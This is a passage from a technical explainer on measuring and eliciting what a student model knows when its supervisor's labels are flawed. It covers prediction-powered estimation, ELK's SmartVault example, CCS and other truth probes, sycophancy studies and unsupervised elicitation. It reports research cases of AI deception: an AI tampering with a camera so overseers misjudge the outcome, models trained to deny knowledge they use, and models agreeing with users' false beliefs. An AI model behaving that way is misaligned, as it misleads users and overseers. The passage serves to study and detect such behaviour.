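3. Subtract the second figure from the first, which gives 78.5%.

The overstatement in step 2 is a − s, the gap between agreement and accuracy from the first section. The method gives the right answer on average, however biased the supervisor is, because the trusted labels measure the bias.

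It doesn't necessarily give a more precise answer. With 200 random trusted labels, the standard error is 3.8 points, compared with 2.9 if we ignore the supervisor altogether. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this loss by adjusting how much weight the cheap labels get. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

$$\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabeled}} g \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labeled}} (Z-\lambda g).$$

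Here U and L are the numbers of unlabeled and labeled items, g is 1 when the supervisor marks the student right, and Z is 1 when the student is actually right. Setting λ to 1 gives the three-step method, and setting it to 0 ignores the supervisor. The best λ in the running example is about 0.01. The student is right on 78.7% of the items where the supervisor marks it right and 77.4% of the rest, so the supervisor's mark is almost useless for predicting whether the student is right.

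A better supervisor would help more, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no such correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. This limit always applies when a student has become more accurate than its supervisor.

Teams can plan for this with the sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which reduce to the ordinary ones when the untrusted labels are uninformative. In the running example, reaching a standard error of 2 points takes about 420 trusted labels, with or without the supervisor's labels. A team that counted the supervisor's labels as trusted would think it needed far fewer.

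*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the trusted set differently, to estimate how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. In the running example, the supervisor accepts 84.7% of the student's right answers and 83.7% of its wrong ones. The usual formula for recovering accuracy from these rates divides by the difference between them, which is only one percentage point here. If we overestimated the second rate by half a percentage point, the estimated accuracy would fall from 78.5% to about 57%.

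A correction measured on one model may also be wrong for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives this as a reason why comparing models is more fragile than scoring one. In the first section's table, the student with 90 repeats agreed with the supervisor 75.5% of the time. If we subtracted the 6 points measured on the student with 180 repeats, we would estimate the 90-repeat student's accuracy at 69.5%. Its true accuracy is 87.5%, so we would choose the worse student. The correction has to be measured separately for each student, although the same trusted labels can be used for all of them.

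### Trusted labels from another dataset

*Trust Functions* describes a method that needs no trusted labels for the task itself. It trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each of the supervisor's labels is correct, and the student learns only from the labels with the highest scores. Because the scores don't depend on disagreement, the method could in principle remove mistakes that the student would otherwise have shared.

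The network still learns from correct answers, but these can come from a different dataset of the same type. For multiple-choice questions, it trained on about 100,000 questions from MMLU, a large general-knowledge test, and then filtered labels for five other tests. The largest student scored 87.1% when trained on the filtered labels, 86.0% on randomly chosen labels and 87.0% on correct answers. It had scored 79.4% before any of this training, so the filter had little room to improve it.

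The results on chess puzzles varied more. Filtering the labels raised one student's score from 38.1% to 44.1%, above the 39.9% it reached with correct labels. But a student from a different model family reached only 41.5% with filtered labels, compared with 54.5% with correct ones.

The number of correct answers makes a large difference. The table shows how often the network gave a correct chess label a higher score than an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%:

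| Correct answers used to train the network | Right label scored higher |
|---|---|
| 100 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 89% |
| 50,000 | 96% |

When the researchers trained the network on chess and tested it on multiple-choice questions, the figure fell to 56%. Even on similar tasks, the network can only learn to recognize the kinds of mistake that occur in the source dataset. If the supervisor has a misconception that appears only in the new task, the unlabeled data would not show that the network had missed it.

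The main multiple-choice experiments also used the target task's answer key to decide how many labels to keep, though not which ones. In practice, a team could use a small trusted set from the target task to choose a cut-off score, and *Trust Functions* gives a procedure for this. To be 95% confident that at most 10% of the selected labels are wrong, the formula requires at least 150 trusted labels above the cut-off, even if every one is correct.

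### When the trusted labels are wrong

The chess experiments also uncovered errors in the answer key. The researchers looked at moves that the network trusted but the key marked as wrong. According to the chess program Stockfish, many of these moves were better than the key's. When the researchers replaced them with the key's moves, which changed fewer than 5% of the training labels, all four students did slightly worse.

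Human labels can be much noisier. Resnick and colleagues simulate a classifier that is right on 99% of items and raters who mislabel 20% of positive items and 30% of negative ones. The classifier scores only 74% against a single rater and 88% against the majority vote of five raters.

Adding raters doesn't always improve the comparison between two classifiers, either. In another of their examples, one classifier is right on 74% of items and the other on 64%. Measured against a single rater, the better classifier scores very slightly higher, but measured against the majority vote of three raters, it scores slightly lower, at 63.1% against 63.3%. The raters are almost evenly split on many items, so even a majority of three is often wrong on those items.

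In the audit, random errors in the trusted labels affect the two samples differently. If 5% of the trusted labels are wrong, the student's estimated lead shrinks from 8.5 points to about 7.7, which would rarely change a decision. The estimated share of errors among agreed items rises from 21% to 24%. But if only 1% of agreed items were really wrong, the same label errors would raise the estimate to about 6%, and most of those apparent errors would be mistakes in the trusted labels. Rechecking every agreed item whose trusted label differs from the agreed answer would remove most of these false errors with little extra work.

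The estimates are much worse if the checker who provides the trusted labels shares the supervisor's misconceptions. Suppose the checker makes a third of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeated, a third of those it corrected, and no others. Sixty of the 180 shared errors are then marked correct, so the estimated share of errors among agreed items falls from 21% to 14%. Forty of the student's 120 corrections are marked wrong. On disputed items, the student now seems to be right 80 times and wrong 75 times, and its measured lead over the supervisor falls from 8.5 points to half a point.

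A checker could easily make the same mistakes as the supervisor if it learned the subject from the same source, or if it sees the supervisor's answer before deciding. Hiding both models' answers from the checker removes the second risk. A second checker with a different background can reveal some of the first checker's mistakes, but not the ones they both make.

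## Can a model's internal states show that it knows better than it says?

A model that repeats its supervisor's mistake may still represent the right answer internally. If we could read that answer, we might catch shared errors that don't show up when we compare outputs. In this section, the supervisor is a human judge, a user or a character named in the prompt. "Knows" means only that the model contains information from which we could reliably predict the truth.

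### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that runs the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each one, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would judge best. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. The videos look fine, but the AI could predict them only by working out what would happen to the diamond or the camera, so that information must be somewhere in the model.

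One remedy is to add a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People label simple scenarios in which they can tell what happened, and training rewards the reporter for matching their labels. Two very different reporters would do well:

- The *direct translator* converts what the model represents into human terms. If the model tracks what is at every point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
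- The *human simulator* takes the actions and the predicted video and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

When the person is right, the two reporters give the same answer and earn the same reward. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The video is the same in both worlds, so the human simulator has to give the same answers.

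Wherever the person is wrong, training favors the human simulator, because the simulator's answer matches the mistaken label. Correcting the labels would only make the direct translator fit them as well as the simulator does. So Christiano and colleagues mostly set labeling mistakes aside and ask which reporter training would find if the labels were perfect. They see no guarantee that it would be the direct translator.

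### Training a probe without labels

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. To train one, researchers run the model on labeled statements, record its activations and adjust the probe's weights to better predict the labels, without changing the model itself.

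If the supervisor provides the labels, the probe can learn the supervisor's beliefs, just as the reporter could. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Turn each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
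2. Record the activations for both. Subtract the average over all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a probe that gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, with the loss

$$L = \bigl[p^+-(1-p^-)\bigr]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05. If both are 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25.

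Reversing every answer barely changes the CCS loss, so the loss doesn't determine which side is "true". The same ambiguity arises with the three judges. In their evaluation, the researchers chose whichever side gave the higher accuracy, which requires some correct labels, though they also describe a method that needs none.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. In a second test, closer to the problem here, the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on that model was 82.1% without the prefix and 83.8% with it. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single model, and the prefix encouraged wrong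 answers in general rather than agreement with one person's beliefs.

### Truth, or whatever stands out most?

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has more than ten words, and let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. A probe that assigns probability h to the "Yes" text and 1 − h to the "No" text has zero loss. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so the researchers also ran experiments.

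In one experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, was asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods classified the reviews no better than chance, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word instead.

Next, the researchers replaced the random word with "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", after describing Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion rather than the content of the review.

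In a third experiment, on sorting texts by topic, the prompt showed Alice answering other questions correctly except when the text was about a company. It didn't include her answer to the question being asked. The CCS probes differed from each other only in their random starting weights, but almost half of them predicted the wrong answers Alice would give about companies. The other two methods usually remained accurate.

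Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in the second experiment, the probes might have only checked whether the word attributed to Alice matched the last word of the prompt. This kind of matching can't explain the results of the third experiment, where there was no such word to match.

A probe trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the truth was available in the activations, but nothing in the unsupervised methods favored it over Alice's view. Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have the same problem. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

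### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

A fair test of a probe needs a model whose output is known to differ from the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by training eight language models on 12 datasets. Each quirky model answers correctly when the prompt names Alice and makes systematic errors when it names Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob answers based only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

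The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. A probe for the correct answer and a probe for the model's next output would give the same results on Alice's prompts, like the two reporters in the vault, but different results on Bob's.

Most of the probes followed the truth. Mallen and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a true statement a higher score than a false one. Guessing would score about 0.5. They then calculated the performance gap recovered, which is how far a probe's score rises from a floor toward a ceiling. The floor was a probe trained on Bob's labels, and the ceiling was one trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When the researchers trained it on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%. Its AUROC in that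 test was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

These results depended on the layer probed. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. A team can choose the layer without labels for Bob's prompts. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as the best layer's probe.

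The best method used correct labels for Alice's prompts. CCS, which uses no labels, recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the data, including Bob's hard questions. This makes CCS much less appealing, since a method without labels is meant to be trained on questions nobody can answer. CCS was also sensitive to wording. In one model, using many different prompt formats instead of one reduced its recovery from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised method's recovery fell only from 87% to 83%.

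Quirky models are an easy case in one respect, because they are trained on correct answers whenever the prompt names Alice. This encourages them to keep track of the truth, unlike training a student only on its supervisor's labels.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments that implanted false facts in models, in some cases by training on documents that treat those facts as true. Standard truth probes then classified the false facts much like genuine knowledge. This suggests that if the student has absorbed a copied mistake this thoroughly, a probe will classify the mistake as true, because the model no longer knows better.

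### Is the right answer still there when a model gives in?

When a model defers to a user, its response to a neutral prompt already shows that it can produce the right answer. A probe might show whether that answer is still present in the model's internal states while it agrees with the user.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions that included a user's belief in a wrong option. On average, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time. The researchers then examined Llama 3.1 8B using the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. This shows roughly which answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

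In the first ten of the model's 32 layers, neither answer had a clear lead. The results for the two kinds of prompt began to diverge at around layers 16 to 19. The correct answer pulled ahead when the prompt was neutral, and the user's answer pulled ahead when the prompt included the user's opinion.

According to Wang and colleagues, when the user's opinion is present, the model never forms a strong preference for the correct answer. The opinion seems to prevent the right answer from emerging rather than replace it after it has formed. Gupta and colleagues later summarized this as a late override of an "already-correct internal representation", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. However, the logit lens detects only preferences that the output step can read, so the model may represent the truth in some other way.

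Wang and colleagues also copied activations from a run with a neutral prompt into a run whose prompt included the user's opinion. This reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the opposite direction made the model sycophantic in 47% of cases. But they copied the activations at layer 32, the last layer, which is close to copying the other run's answer, so the results reveal little about where the answer changed.

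*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models register a user's mistake. The study examined *attention heads*, components that move information between words, in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each head, Pandey measured how much the output differed between true and false statements, and how much it differed between users with right and wrong beliefs. The heads with the largest differences were mostly the same in both cases, with a median overlap of 67%.

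Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements went from 69% to 70%. These heads evidently help the model resist a user's false belief. The accuracy test is less informative for Qwen3-8B, which scored 50% before and after, or chance level if half the statements were true.

Pandey concludes that models notice the error and agree anyway. The comparison of heads doesn't quite establish this by itself, because it averages over all the prompts with wrong beliefs, including those where the model disagreed with the user, which were the majority for Gemma-2-2B. Showing that the model knew better when it gave in would require finding the signal on the prompts where it agreed with the user.

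Training can reduce sycophancy without removing this signal. Llama 3.3 70B shares its pretraining with Llama 3.1 70B and is about a tenth as sycophantic, but the shared heads remain. A probe for the signal could therefore keep working after a model's behavior has changed, but it wouldn't show how often the model gives in.

#### Probes that fail on another kind of agreement

A probe may also fail when the user's claim is an opinion and not a fact. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes to recognize sycophantic replies in conversations where a user insisted on a false claim, and others where the user insisted on an opinion. They then tested each probe on both kinds:

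| AUROC | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, trained on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained on opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

In Llama, the probe trained on facts did only a little better than guessing on opinions, so the single internal signature of sycophancy that Gemma's results suggest may not exist in other models. Training on both kinds raised the AUROC to 0.92 on each, but this requires knowing in advance which kinds of sycophancy matter.

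These probes read the activations at the end of a finished reply, so they may partly detect the reply's content. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tests this by comparing probes with classifiers given only the text. The probe beat the text classifier by 15.2 points on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the text classifier did better by 8.7 points on Falcon-H1R. When a text classifier does at least as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

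### What a probe has to be tested on

A probe's accuracy is evidence that it tracks the truth only if the test includes items on which the supervisor is known to be wrong. Suppose a team has 200 trusted labels, and the supervisor is right on 140 of the items and wrong on 60. It tests two probes:

| | Probe P | Probe Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the supervisor is right (of 140) | 133 | 119 |
| Right where the supervisor is wrong (of 60) | 12 | 45 |
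| Overall accuracy | 72.5% | 82% |

If the team had tested the probes only on questions that people can answer reliably, P would have looked better, scoring 95% to Q's 85%. But P repeats 48 of the supervisor's 60 mistakes, so it mostly tracks the supervisor's beliefs. Q corrects 75% of those 60 mistakes, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

The 60 mistakes should include the kinds the team is worried about, because Llama's probes transferred so badly. The model must also be able to get these items right, which the team can check with a neutral prompt or a ceiling student. Otherwise, a working probe may find nothing because the model doesn't know the answers. The team should also compare the probe with a text classifier and with probes whose weights are random. Mallen and colleagues note that some random probes score well once someone uses labels to choose which direction means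 "true".

Even a probe that passes doesn't explain the model's behavior, because a representation can predict a behavior without causing it, as *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* points out. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it, as Pandey did by silencing attention heads.

A probe can be useful without being more accurate than the model's output. Mallen and colleagues argue that a probe helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the model and the human labelers. It could then serve as the independent judge in the three-judge method, unless the student model whose internal states it reads has come to represent copied mistakes as true.

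### Letting the model label its own data

Reading activations may not be the best way to find out what a model knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective methods for uncovering the secret involved writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model finish it, without looking at its activations.

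Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, also work only with a model's outputs. Their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), has a pretrained model label a dataset and then trains the model on those labels. It scores a complete set of labels D by

$$U(D)=\alpha\,P(D)-I(D).$$

To calculate P, the method hides one label at a time, shows the model all the others as examples, and adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to the hidden labels. If the labels mark which solutions to arithmetic problems are correct, the model can infer each one from the rest, but not if the labels are random. Labeling everything "true" would also be predictable, so the term I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labeled true. The weight α balances P against I. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or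 revises one at a time, repairing contradictions and mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

Models trained on ICM labels did as well as models trained on correct answers at checking arithmetic solutions and spotting common misconceptions. The second result is especially relevant here because labelling claims by what most people believe would also have been coherent, but the method found the truth instead. It was also 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with about 60% for human annotators. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with ICM labels matched, on average, the scores of one trained with the company's human labels. It did better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding.

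ICM can find only patterns that are already natural to the pretrained model. It did no better than chance when the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains that methods of this kind favor the labels with the shortest description according to the pretrained model. If the supervisor's beliefs have a shorter description than the truth, these methods would favor labels that match those beliefs.

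Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this danger in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave a model two solutions to each mathematics problem, one of them correct, and added a character who agreed with one chosen at random. This reduced the accuracy of existing methods, including CCS and probes trained on easier labeled questions. The character's agreement was more distracting than extra punctuation or a change of tense. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning.

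The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples had the same correct label, and when some questions had no right answer. Combining several predictors, or adding labels from an easier task, only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues used a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. Earlier work had found it about equally accurate, but the full method might do somewhat better.

### Telling the model who is judging

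*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) keeps the flawed supervisor but describes its flaws to the model. During training, each prompt includes a label for how easily the evaluator is swayed. After training, the researchers give the model a label for a stricter evaluator than any it saw in training, hoping it will use what it knows to satisfy that evaluator.

One experiment tested this with one-digit addition. A user proposed an answer, and a 7-billion-parameter model said whether it was correct. Rejecting a false answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned s points, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the test used a suggestibility label of 0%.

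False agreement averaged 47.9% after training without labels, 47.6% with shuffled labels and 21.6% with correct ones. In three of the nine runs with correct labels, the model failed to overcome its original tendency to agree. If those three runs stayed close to their original rate of false agreement, the other six must have averaged roughly 10%.

The test was easier than it sounds because the model had already trained with evaluators who rewarded honesty. For labels below 100%, rejecting a false answer earned more than accepting it, and the 0% label only extended that pattern. Ordinary training also hadn't taught the model to agree, since its rate of false agreement was already 47.4% beforehand. If the values of s were evenly spread, accepting and rejecting false answers earned the same on average, so without labels the rewards gave the model little incentive to change.

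In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained models only on politically slanted articles, which lowered even-handedness from 82.0% to 49.8%. Correct labels raised it to 64.8%, so the method reversed a little under half of the drop.

In both experiments, the researchers knew how the supervisor was flawed because they had designed the flaw. A team with a real supervisor would first have to discover that supervisor's flaws. The bookkeeping examiner, for instance, can't write a label that warns about her mistake, because she doesn't know she is making it.
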